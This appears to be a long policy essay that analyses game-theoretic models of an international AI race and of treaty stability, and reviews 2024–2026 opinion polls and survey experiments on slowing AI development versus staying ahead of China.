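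*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies two models of such treaties. In the first, the number of members, the terms and the behaviour of outsiders are determined jointly. In the second, countries face the same choice repeatedly and can punish a cheat, but only with punishments they would not prefer to negotiate away when the time came. In both models, when many countries share the resource, treaties achieve little beyond what countries would have done anyway.

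A simplified version, again with invented numbers, shows why. Each of ten countries can hold back, giving up 3.5 units of benefit to provide 1 unit to every country, including itself. If all ten hold back, each ends up 6.5 units ahead. But a member that leaves while the others continue to hold back regains 3.5 units and loses only 1.

At least four countries must hold back for each of them to gain, and with exactly four, each gains 0.5. If one of the four leaves, the other three would lose by continuing, so they stop, and the one that left gains nothing. This gives each of the four a reason to stay. A fifth country would do better outside, because the other four would continue without it. The treaty therefore settles at four members out of ten, and the six outsiders gain 4 each, eight times as much as each member.

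How far this applies to AI depends on how the risk arises. If each project adds a little risk, a large treaty would face the same pressure to shrink. But if one builder can undo everyone else's restraint, a capable country that leaves can't expect the others' restraint to keep protecting it. A small treaty among such countries might therefore last, although a member that expected to gain enough from building would still leave.

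Penalties could keep a larger group of countries in the treaty, but Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. In the two-country example, a penalty that nobody expects to be imposed leaves the lone builder's gain at 10. Past treaties have used various clauses to avoid this problem.

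### The security dilemma

The assurance game is also called the stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau. Hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag, but each will leave his post if he thinks another is about to, and saying so makes the others more nervous. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses the story to explain how states that all want peace can still end up in an arms race.

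Even a government that means to keep a treaty cannot bind its successors. Many of the things a state does to protect itself also make other states less safe, which Jervis calls the security dilemma. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy strong enough for that could also raid other countries' coasts. An American AI project that its supporters see as insurance against China could look to Chinese leaders like a bid for domination.

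Katzke and Futerman point out that if superintelligence could cancel out nuclear deterrence, as some supporters of racing believe, a nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack the data centres used to develop it before the project was finished. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that experts disagree about whether superintelligence could do this. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat a superintelligence's attempts to neutralise an enemy's missiles. Rendall and colleagues add that even if Fearon is right, the fear of losing deterrence might be enough to make governments quicker to shoot in a crisis.

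Jervis argues that the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more than anything else. A hunter who will starve if he doesn't eat today may go after the rabbit even if he likes venison and trusts his companions. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see what others do. Jervis cites the argument over whether the United States should rush to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country was strong enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought one would almost certainly mean catastrophe. People now disagree about AI in much the same way. In the two-country example, increasing the abstainer's loss from 15 to 50 raises the required confidence from 38% to 83%.

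Jervis found that the dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. AI seems to meet the second condition poorly, since a data centre training a model for hospitals looks much like one training a model for cyberwarfare. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so each of two rivals could believe it was ahead.

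Jervis also gives an example of how people can skew this sort of reasoning from the start. A British army memorandum of 1903 compared what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, and it favoured building. It left out the possibility that neither side would build. The argument that America must build superintelligence because China will has the same flaw, unless the person making it has first asked whether both could abstain.

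### A race with no way to stop

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that race to build the first powerful AI and can't agree to stop. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

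Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Giving up a little safety makes a team likelier to win, but it also makes a disaster likelier if that team does win. If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, these two effects balance when s = μ/(en), where n is the number of teams. The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. It rises with more teams or more enmity and falls when capability matters more than cutting corners. Setting μ to 1 in the paper's formulas gives these chances of disaster:

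| | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In these results, which are not forecasts, two less hostile teams are much safer than two bitter enemies. More teams usually means more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. The winner of a crowded race then tends to be strong enough to take precautions and still win.

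Surprisingly, the race in this model is safest when teams don't know who is ahead. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. The teams can't choose to stop, and even the safest option, s = 1, means building the AI carefully. The result therefore applies more to a race that breaks out after a treaty collapses than to the decision to sign one. It still matters for inspections, because inspectors who count chips also learn who is ahead. It suggests that they should find out whether a country is complying and as little as possible about how good its models are.

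Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to reassure a rival often exposes military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think this problem would be smaller for superintelligence than for AI in general, because inspectors could tell a superintelligence project apart from most civilian work. They concede that telling them apart would become harder if developers could train a superintelligence with far less compute or across many sites.

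### Which game is it?

People who call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma mean that each side would build advanced AI no matter what the other did. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any arms control agreement would be extremely unstable, because a country a few months behind might never catch up. Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, says a country that abstained would lack the kind of deterrent that nuclear powers have, because if building a superintelligence amounts to using it, nobody can hold one in reserve to strike back with.

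Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, questioned the comparison to an arms race in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). She wrote in Time in 2023 that one side can at least get ahead and win an ordinary arms race, whereas the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. She compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by walking carefully, but one man is tempted to sprint because he thinks Bob might, and that he would sprint more carefully than Bob. In her view, each side's best choice depends on factors such as how much a slower pace improves safety and whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster.

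Grace (2026) also distinguishes what people are doing from what is in their interest. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, cities hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do the same, and nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. She argues that seeing other cities do this is a poor reason to join in.

Grace's argument holds only up to a point. In the two-country example, if the other country is certain to build, building is the better reply, even if the other country is making a mistake. The argument works best against people who take the race as proof that nobody could be persuaded to stop, and less well against someone who has tried persuasion and failed.

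*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, models the disagreement with Aschenbrenner and Ash algebraically. If neither side builds, both get 0. If either side builds, the winner has a probability q of losing control, in which case both sides lose D. Otherwise the winner gains W and the other side loses W. Building alone beats a mutual pause only if (1 − q)W is greater than qD, so the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once q passes W/(W + D). That threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

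That formula doesn't include how bad it is to come second, so Ash's fear of losing can't make the game a prisoner's dilemma. The essay is right about this, but I put less weight on the label than its author does.

When the risk of catastrophe is just past the crossing point, a country must be nearly certain that its rival will hold back before restraint makes sense. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and the chance of it is 12%, the country must be at least 81% sure that its rival will hold back. At a 20% chance, it needs to be only 44% sure. A government that is less sure than it needs to be will build, as it would in a prisoner's dilemma.

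Katzke and Futerman face the same difficulty. They argue that anyone who believes the case for racing should prefer mutual restraint, because an AI strong enough to defeat a superpower could also destroy the country that made it or help a few people seize power there. They therefore call the race a "trust dilemma", another name for the assurance game. But in one of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. It considers Chinese domination no better than extinction, so it builds. It would do better to hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too.

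The RAND research organisation's report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) is more cautious about cooperation. In its model, one of two countries will certainly develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking at most or all important tasks. Each country chooses only whether to speed up, and if either does, both lose c. Coming first is worth A and coming second is worth B. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival speeds up wins with probability x, which is below one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a coordination game if it is smaller.

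Suppose that coming first is worth 80 more than coming second and that the slower country would win 30% of the time. Speeding up alone then raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 70%, which is worth 16. Cooperation can hold only if the shared harm from speeding up is greater than 16.

In many games, players who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation by threatening to retaliate later. Abraham and colleagues point out that the arrival of AGI ends the game, which weakens the threat. As long as AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, the ordinary returns from AI matter more, and countries can keep cooperating if a steady pace leaves them both better off than a race. As AGI gets closer, the prize for reaching it counts for more, so if that prize outweighs the risk, an agreement is easier to keep early than late. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General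 Intelligence* (2026), also from RAND, finds that risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents the recent model most favourable to a treaty. It is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. In the model, two states each choose to race or pause, and winning the race carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Whether a state should race or pause depends mainly on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning safely.

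The paper's formulas compare how bad catastrophe would be with how good winning would be. Take two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little doubt that superintelligence is possible. If catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both states race. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause too. Above that, each pauses whatever the other does. With more doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. When one state is well ahead, it can also happen that the leader pauses while the other keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it.

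Roussel and colleagues think governments are taking the danger more seriously, and cite the open letters of 2023, the international summit at Bletchley Park that year and the AI safety institutes that followed. That evidence is getting old, and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump in September 2026 proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is hard to reconcile with a rising fear of catastrophe in the White House. They also think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, loud American talk of a race could do real damage by giving China less reason to expect American restraint.

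These models reach different conclusions about unilateral restraint largely because they make different assumptions about how much it reduces the danger. In the RAND model, once one country speeds up, both suffer the full harm whatever the other does. In the philosophy teacher's essay, the chance of losing control is the same whether one side builds or two. Restraint by one side alone can't reduce the danger in either model, so it is never worthwhile. In Roussel's model, a state that pauses might still reach superintelligence first and would then do so safely, so pausing alone does reduce the danger. The two-country example falls between these positions, since one country abstaining alone cuts the risk from 30% to 20%. Nobody has measured how much unilateral restraint would reduce the risk in reality, and someone who is sure that restraint is pointless unless everyone joins is, in effect,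 assuming that the reduction is close to zero.

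## What opinion polls show about slowing AI and falling behind

In 2026 most Americans told pollsters that AI was moving too fast, and many also wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. We can't tell from these answers whether they would accept restraint only if other countries joined, because pollsters mostly asked about American companies and didn't say what others would be doing. Results also differ widely between questions with slightly different wording.

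### Too fast, slow down or stop

In 2026, five national pollsters asked Americans about the pace of AI. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) lists their questions and results side by side. The margins of error range from 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points.

| Pollster and dates | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI in the US moving too quickly or too slowly? | 59% too quickly, 33% about right, 6% too slowly |
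| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What should US AI companies do about the speed of research and development? | 12% stop, 43% slow down, 37% keep the current pace, 7% speed up |
| Quinnipiac University, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should US AI companies stop or slow down work on powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster? | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% keep the current pace, 5% move faster |
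| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI technology in the US developing too fast or not fast enough? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% not fast enough |
| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly, 21% about right, 1% too slowly |

The CBS and Quinnipiac polls were about a week apart, yet 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to stop and only 12% of CBS's did. Opinion may have moved a little during the week, but probably not by that much. Quinnipiac's question gave a reason to stop and a point at which work could resume, and CBS's gave neither. CBS also asked about AI research and development in general, which includes software for hospitals, while Quinnipiac asked only about "powerful AI systems".

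Quinnipiac's wording was also lopsided. People happy with the current pace had to choose an option that did not mention safety, listed next to two that did. That may partly explain why only 14% chose it, compared with 37% in the CBS poll.

Some Republicans seem to think AI is moving too fast without wanting companies to slow down, though the polls that suggest this used different samples. Between 54% and 59% of Republicans said the pace was too fast in the Fox, AP-NORC and Economist polls, but only 41% told CBS that companies should slow down or stop. Among Democrats the CBS figure was 68%, within the range of 64% to 82% who called the pace too fast in other polls. Concern about China may be one reason for the Republican gap, since the Los Angeles Times reports that President Trump opposes a slowdown on the grounds that it would give China an advantage. Other Republicans may distrust whoever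 would carry out the slowdown.

AP-NORC is a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Its respondents come from a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling, according to Labow (2026), *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Its 64% is therefore probably the best single figure for American adults. Some other pollsters interview only likely voters, who tend to be older than the general population. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60, so polls of likely voters may slightly understate how many adults want a slowdown.

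### Safety against speed

Support for caution is highest when slower development is the only drawback. In September 2026, 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). When Gallup asked about government rules for AI safety and data security, 9% of adults wanted to reduce them for the sake of speed and 11% were unsure, which leaves about 80% for keeping the rules. In a 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% wanted businesses to get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23% preferred rapid progress, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025).

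The wording of these three questions makes a fast pace hard to defend. The Harris poll presented it as rushing and risking mistakes, and none of the questions included the usual reason for hurrying, which is that a rival might develop advanced AI first. The results do suggest that hardly anyone values speed for its own sake, so if many people oppose a slowdown, they must be worried about its other effects.

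A poll's sponsor also matters. The AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that Time describes as advocating "a more cautious path" in AI development, interviewed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 82% agreed that companies should hold off on building AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements, and this one mentioned no drawbacks.

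Fewer people oppose building such systems at all. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports an October 2026 Bryson Gillette study which found that just over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. The two results are compatible, because someone who wants proof of control first may accept companies building the system once that proof exists.

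### How many people want to stay ahead

Most Americans think it is at least somewhat important for their country to lead in AI, but fewer than half think it is extremely or very important. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, 43% called American leadership extremely or very important, 34% called it somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not important at all (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). Adults under 30 were the least likely to call it extremely or very important, at 26%, compared with 56% of those aged 65 and over.

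AP-NORC also counted only the top two answers. Slightly fewer than half of its respondents gave one of those answers for competing with China, and about eight in ten did for keeping AI under human control. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 69% called it important to keep competing with China in developing AI, according to an Arabic-language news report, El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Quinnipiac may have added "somewhat important" to "very important", as it did to reach its 91% in favour of guardrails. That would explain most of the difference from AP-NORC.

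In the same Quinnipiac poll, 81% of respondents said safety mattered more than staying at the forefront of AI innovation and 14% said the opposite, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). If both reports are right, at least half of the respondents called competition with China important but still put safety first.

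The CBS poll is weaker evidence that the same people hold both views. In the poll, 55% wanted companies to slow down or stop, and CBS News reports that "most" thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. If "most" means just over half, as few as about 5% of respondents could hold both views. The true overlap is probably much larger, but the published figures don't prove it.

Pollsters who ask about "keeping America's lead" also assume that the United States is ahead, which many respondents don't believe. In the Pew survey, only 12% thought the United States was ahead of China in developing AI, while 36% thought China was ahead, 18% thought they were level and 33% weren't sure. Some people who think China is ahead may conclude that the United States would lose little by pausing, while others may conclude that it can't risk a pause.

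### Choosing between caution and a lead

A forced choice is more informative, provided that choosing caution means giving something up. Fox News interviewed 1,001 registered voters between 12 and 15 December 2025, under the direction of one Democratic and one Republican polling firm. About eight in ten preferred careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. But as Fox describes the choice, careful development didn't mean letting China get ahead. Voters who thought the country could be careful and still win would have chosen careful development, so the result can't show how many would give up the lead.

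In a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters between 3 and 7 April 2026, a majority wanted stricter AI rules even if this might give China the lead, and more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it. The firm's article gives no percentages for this question, so the majority could be narrow. Stricter rules can also be much milder than a pause. In an earlier survey of 2,299 voters in March 2025, a majority preferred stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive. A majority also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's AI development.

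An older poll found the opposite order of priorities. The research firm Public First asked American adults to choose between staying at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly, even if this meant slowing down and "letting other countries like China take the lead". *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports that 43% chose the frontier and 35% chose responsible development, leaving about 22% undecided. The split appeared across parties and age groups, though older, richer and more right-wing people were slightly more likely to choose the frontier.

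When Public First asked for reasons, people who chose the frontier mostly cited the danger of letting a country such as China get ahead. One Republican man aged 55 to 64 wrote that other countries would have no limits, and "if we put limits on they will pass us". Another Republican man in the same age group, who chose responsible development, also saw China as a threat but thought the United States could "deal with China better than the threat of AI amok". The two men seem to disagree about how dangerous AI is.

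Public First polled Americans again for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026, interviewing 2,064 adults online. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48% favoured a pause, 31% wanted development to continue and 22% didn't know. Among people who had voted for Trump in 2024, 44% favoured a pause and 40% wanted to continue. On the left, the figures were 58% and 28%.

The Blaze describes the Politico poll question as a choice about pausing AI to reduce risk. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's own summary, which says Americans were split on whether it was acceptable to "slow down and potentially fall behind". If the question included that warning, almost half of American adults were willing to risk falling behind. In the same poll, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, so a fair number of people must see that possibility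 without favouring a pause.

Opinion may well have shifted towards caution between the two Public First polls, but they don't clearly show that it reversed. The 2024 question had China taking the lead, whereas Politico's summary of the 2026 poll says only that the country might fall behind. Interviewing for the 2026 poll also began the day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, when warnings from AI company employees were in the headlines, so some of the support for slowing AI may fade.

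### Wanting a slowdown and a lead

These answers are consistent if a country can slow down without losing its position. In motor racing, drivers slow down behind a safety car after a crash and may not overtake, so the leader stays in the lead. A person who says that AI is moving too fast and that the United States must stay ahead of China may want something similar, and a treaty is the nearest equivalent. Someone with this view means both answers sincerely, but wants the United States to slow down only if China does too.

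Other respondents may want to slow some kinds of AI but not others. Someone could want to stop work on AI that might escape human control and still want American companies to lead in medical AI. Pollsters who ask about "AI" in general can't tell this person apart from someone who wants to slow all of it.

A single fear can also lead someone to give both answers. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing harm. Someone who fears misuse could want American companies to slow down so that criminals don't get more powerful tools, and also want the US to stay ahead of a hostile government. That person might think an American pause that China ignored would make the danger worse.

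People may also want the lead so that their country can set the rules. Time reported that in a June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, 50% of voters thought the United States should use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing. Only 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. The more popular option depends on American enforcement rather than Chinese consent, so the voters who chose it weren't necessarily endorsing a treaty between equals. But the result suggests that many people who value the lead aren't asking for a race.

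Finally, some people have probably never compared the two goals. Many will tell a pollster that both safety and leadership are important until they have to choose between them.

### Support for a law at home

Support for a national law could be read as support for unilateral restraint, since the law would restrict American developers whether or not China did the same. In September 2026 Data for Progress, a left-leaning polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to temporarily pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 68% supported it, including 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it.

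The 63% is surprising because only 41% of Republicans told CBS in the same month that companies should slow down or stop. People probably find it easier to approve a proposal with a stated purpose than to choose "slow down" from a list. A 22-point shift in Republican opinion within days would not have gone unnoticed. Sanders and Casar also combined their pause with a new regulator and safety rules, so a voter could approve the package because of the rules. Public First's 2024 results are consistent with this. Only 22% wanted an immediate ban on new AI research and 35% called it a bad idea, although just 23% thought that trying to create superintelligence was a good idea.

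Support for the Sanders-Casar proposal was also 20 points higher than support for a pause in the Politico poll, partly because the two polls had different shares of undecided respondents. Among respondents with an opinion, 73% supported the proposal and 61% supported the pause, a gap of 12 points. Politico's mention of falling behind could explain some of that gap, but so could the difference between likely voters and all adults, or the pollster's sympathies.

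None of this proves that 68% of voters would want the United States to stop alone. Common Dreams doesn't say whether Data for Progress told respondents what other countries would do, and some supporters may have assumed that China would also stop or could not catch up. The same doubt applies to the Future of Life Institute's finding that 64% support an immediate pause.

### Agreements with other countries

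In November 2023, the AI Policy Institute asked American voters whether China and the United States should agree to ban AI in drone warfare, and 59% supported this while 20% did not, according to Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*. Such an agreement would restrain both countries, so respondents could support it without accepting restraint by the United States alone. The month before, the same institute found that 71% of US adults disapproved of the chip designer Nvidia selling high-performance chips to China. Many Americans evidently want to limit what China can build while also making agreements with it, as some treaty proposals would do.

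Public First's 2024 poll covered some of the measures that a wider agreement would need. Of those polled, 59% supported an intergovernmental organisation to monitor AI safety and security, and 53% supported tracking the data centres and advanced chips that could be used to develop advanced AI. Respondents could say that a measure wasn't necessary yet but might be later, so these majorities wanted action at the time. Monitoring is much less restrictive than a ban, though, and Public First didn't ask whether Americans would accept foreign inspectors.

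Americans' general attitudes to China have softened. People's Daily's *US think tank survey finds majority of Americans say US should undertake* (2025) reports a July 2025 survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, an American think tank. It found that 53% of Americans favoured friendly cooperation and engagement with China, the first majority since 2019, while 44% preferred to limit its power. 24 Chasa's *КМГ*, a Bulgarian article, reports that the share favouring cooperation had reached 57% by September 2026, and that support among Republicans had risen 10 points in a year. People's Daily is a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in this story, but it did not conduct the survey.

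A voter who favours more trade and student exchanges with China could easily still oppose slowing AI development. In the same 2025 survey, both parties' supporters put keeping America's edge in high technology among their top priorities, along with avoiding conflict. The Maryland survey's finding of 74% support for a treaty on autonomous weapons is more directly relevant, but it concerns weapons rather than the training of advanced AI.

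### Students at two Chinese universities

Whether China would comply depends on its government, but Chinese opinion is still useful for comparison. Corvino and Li surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University in April 2024, and found that 43% opposed a worldwide six-month pause on large AI systems while 35% supported it. They recruited respondents through online forums open only to current students and paid each up to 20 yuan, or about $2.80.

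The rest of the survey suggests that students opposed a worldwide pause mostly because they didn't see enough danger to justify stopping, and probably not mainly because they feared a holdout. Only 17% thought AI could threaten the human race, while 64% disagreed, and 80% expected AI to do more good than harm.

However, about 85% of the students wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, and 61% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Corvino and Li warn that students may have given the answers they thought were safe. The students gave their WeChat account names to be paid, and support for regulation and for cooperation with the United States matches their government's position. The pause question was less political, so answers to it may be more candid.

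These students attend the two most prestigious universities in Beijing and don't represent China's public. Corvino and Li report on a separate survey of a Chinese sample by the Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing research organisation. In that survey, 27% supported a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and about another 6% supported one on all large-model research. It also found that 91% wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for large models used in social services.

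Support for a pause was higher in the United States. In YouGov polls from 2023, 58% to 61% of Americans supported a pause on certain kinds of AI development, depending on the framing, and 19% to 23% opposed it. The American polls are older and cover the general public, so the comparison is rough. But if Chinese leaders share the students' view of the danger, an American promise of restraint may not be enough to bring them into a treaty.

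### Why these polls can't measure conditional support

Suppose a pollster asks, "Should AI companies slow down?" People who would accept a slowdown only if China slowed too have to guess what China would do. They will say yes if they picture everyone slowing down and no if they picture China racing ahead, so the result depends partly on what people imagined. In the invented example below, two very different publics give exactly the same answer.

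| Share of adults | Public A | Public B |
|---|---|---|
| Support a slowdown whatever China does | 60% | 20% |
| Support one only if China slows down too | 0% | 50% |
| Oppose one either way | 40% | 30% |
| Say yes to the pollster, if four in five conditional supporters picture China slowing down | 60% | 60% |

Two hypothetical publics could both show 60% support for slowing AI in a poll that doesn't specify what China would do. In Public A, support would stay at 60% whether or not China agreed to slow down. In Public B, it would rise to 70% if China agreed and fall to 20% if China refused. A politician who relied on the poll could therefore be making a safe decision or a disastrous one. None of the five poll questions about the pace of AI development in 2026 specified what China would do, so their results are compatible with either kind of public.

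Poll answers are easier to interpret when the question asks whether people would accept a slowdown even if China takes the lead. In Public First's 2024 poll, 35% of Americans said they would, which is close to supporting unilateral restraint. But the 43% who preferred to stay at the frontier are still a mixed group. Some, like the man who complained that other countries would have no limits, might well accept limits that applied to everyone, while others want the most powerful AI regardless of what China does. Treating the whole 43% as opponents of a treaty therefore overestimates the opposition.

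The students' question has the opposite bias. Since the pause was worldwide, students who would support one only if other countries joined could say yes along with those who would pause regardless. The 35% figure is therefore close to the most support that a promise of full compliance could have won from them at that point. If some students said no because they didn't believe other countries would stop, reliable inspections might have raised the figure a little.

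The most useful evidence so far on American opinion comes from the Politico poll and Change Research's forced-choice question. They suggest that about half the public would accept a pause or stricter rules at some risk of losing ground to China, so it would be wrong to say that Americans in general insist on every country complying first. But both pollsters apparently described losing ground as a possibility, so people who thought it unlikely could support the restrictions without being willing to fall behind. Support could be much lower if China had publicly refused to join and was still developing advanced AI.

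## Survey experiments on support for AI agreements

Ordinary polls leave respondents to guess what China would do. In a survey experiment, researchers write several versions of a question and randomly assign each respondent to one. If the groups are large enough, they will have similar mixes of ages, parties and existing opinions, so a large difference in their answers must come from the wording. Comparing people who trust China with people who don't can't isolate the cause of a difference in their answers, because the two groups also differ in many other ways.

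Chance could still explain a gap of up to about 6 percentage points between groups of 500 people when opinion is evenly split. An experiment also tests only what the researchers varied, and no published experiment seems to have varied whether China, or every country, takes part in an AI treaty. Existing studies varied the arguments people read, the number of countries in an agreement, or the level of government that makes the rules.

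### Arguments about an arms race

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran an early experiment for a 2019 report on American opinion. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then a research group at the University of Oxford, gives the results. Zhang and Dafoe told all 2,000 respondents that analysts thought an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more, and the others each read one of three short news articles. The first argued for heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The second warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk. The third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

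Respondents then rated two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the race worse. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

Only the Musk article had a clear effect. It reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, but respondents rated how far they agreed, so this figure is not the share of people who changed their minds. GovAI reports no matching rise in support for cooperation. People who read the article did favour cooperation over investment, but apparently because their support for investment had fallen.

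With three articles and two statements, the researchers had six chances to find an effect. Hawking's article made much the same point as Musk's but had no effect, so the effect of Musk's article may be partly due to chance. The article about staying ahead of China may have had little effect because the comparison group had also just read about an arms race.

Many respondents didn't treat the two policies as alternatives. The correlation between agreement with one and agreement with the other was −0.05, close to zero, whereas it would have been strongly negative if they had. According to GovAI, it was −0.12 among those who read the Musk article, which still means that one answer explains less than 2% of the variation in the other. The 2026 polls found a similar mixture of support for caution and for staying ahead.

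Zhang and Dafoe also described mild forms of cooperation, such as joint work between American and Chinese laboratories and common safety standards, neither of which would require anyone to stop training larger models. Someone who supports an agreement only if China joins could easily favor these, since cooperation with China requires China to take part.

The researchers separately asked how likely it was that the two countries could cooperate on particular AI problems. The average answers ranged from 40% for preventing intrusive surveillance to 48% for making AI systems share human values. Americans could evidently support cooperation while giving it no more than an even chance.

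### Do people prefer agreements with more members?

Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, came closer to the question of countries that refuse to join. They surveyed 45,135 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, India and China between June and August 2024. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages with randomly varied features, to measure how much each feature matters.

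Each respondent compared pairs of proposals for governing AI internationally. A proposal had 40, 80, 120 or 160 of the world's 195 countries taking part. It was written by the UN, the EU, the United States, China, or India and Brazil together. Enforcement was global, multilateral, domestic or absent, and the subject ranged from personal data to autonomous weapons. If a feature doesn't affect respondents' choices, proposals with it should be chosen about half the time.

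Across the six countries combined, respondents most strongly preferred broad participation. They also favoured UN-led proposals and some of the stronger forms of enforcement. The effects look moderate, since most features fall between about 40% and 55% in the charts for individual countries. The results come from presentation slides that include a request for feedback, so the final estimates may change.

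This is the best evidence so far that people care how many countries join an AI agreement. Gallego and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: a broad agreement works better, and it overcomes the temptation to leave the effort to others. They didn't test these separately. People may also think an agreement among 160 countries is more legitimate, or simply prefer the bigger number when they know little else about a proposal.

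The number of members also doesn't show which countries they are. An agreement among 40 countries could include every country able to build advanced AI, while one among 160 could leave out both the United States and China. Respondents probably assumed that a larger agreement was more likely to include the countries they worried about. Because even the largest agreement left out 35 countries, the experiment can't show whether people value full participation more than near-full participation. Someone who chose the broader of two proposals might still accept the narrower one if it were the only one on offer.

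Some proposals had China as the author. This might reassure people, because a country that writes an agreement presumably intends to join it, but it might also make them suspect that the terms favour China. The experiment can't separate these two effects.

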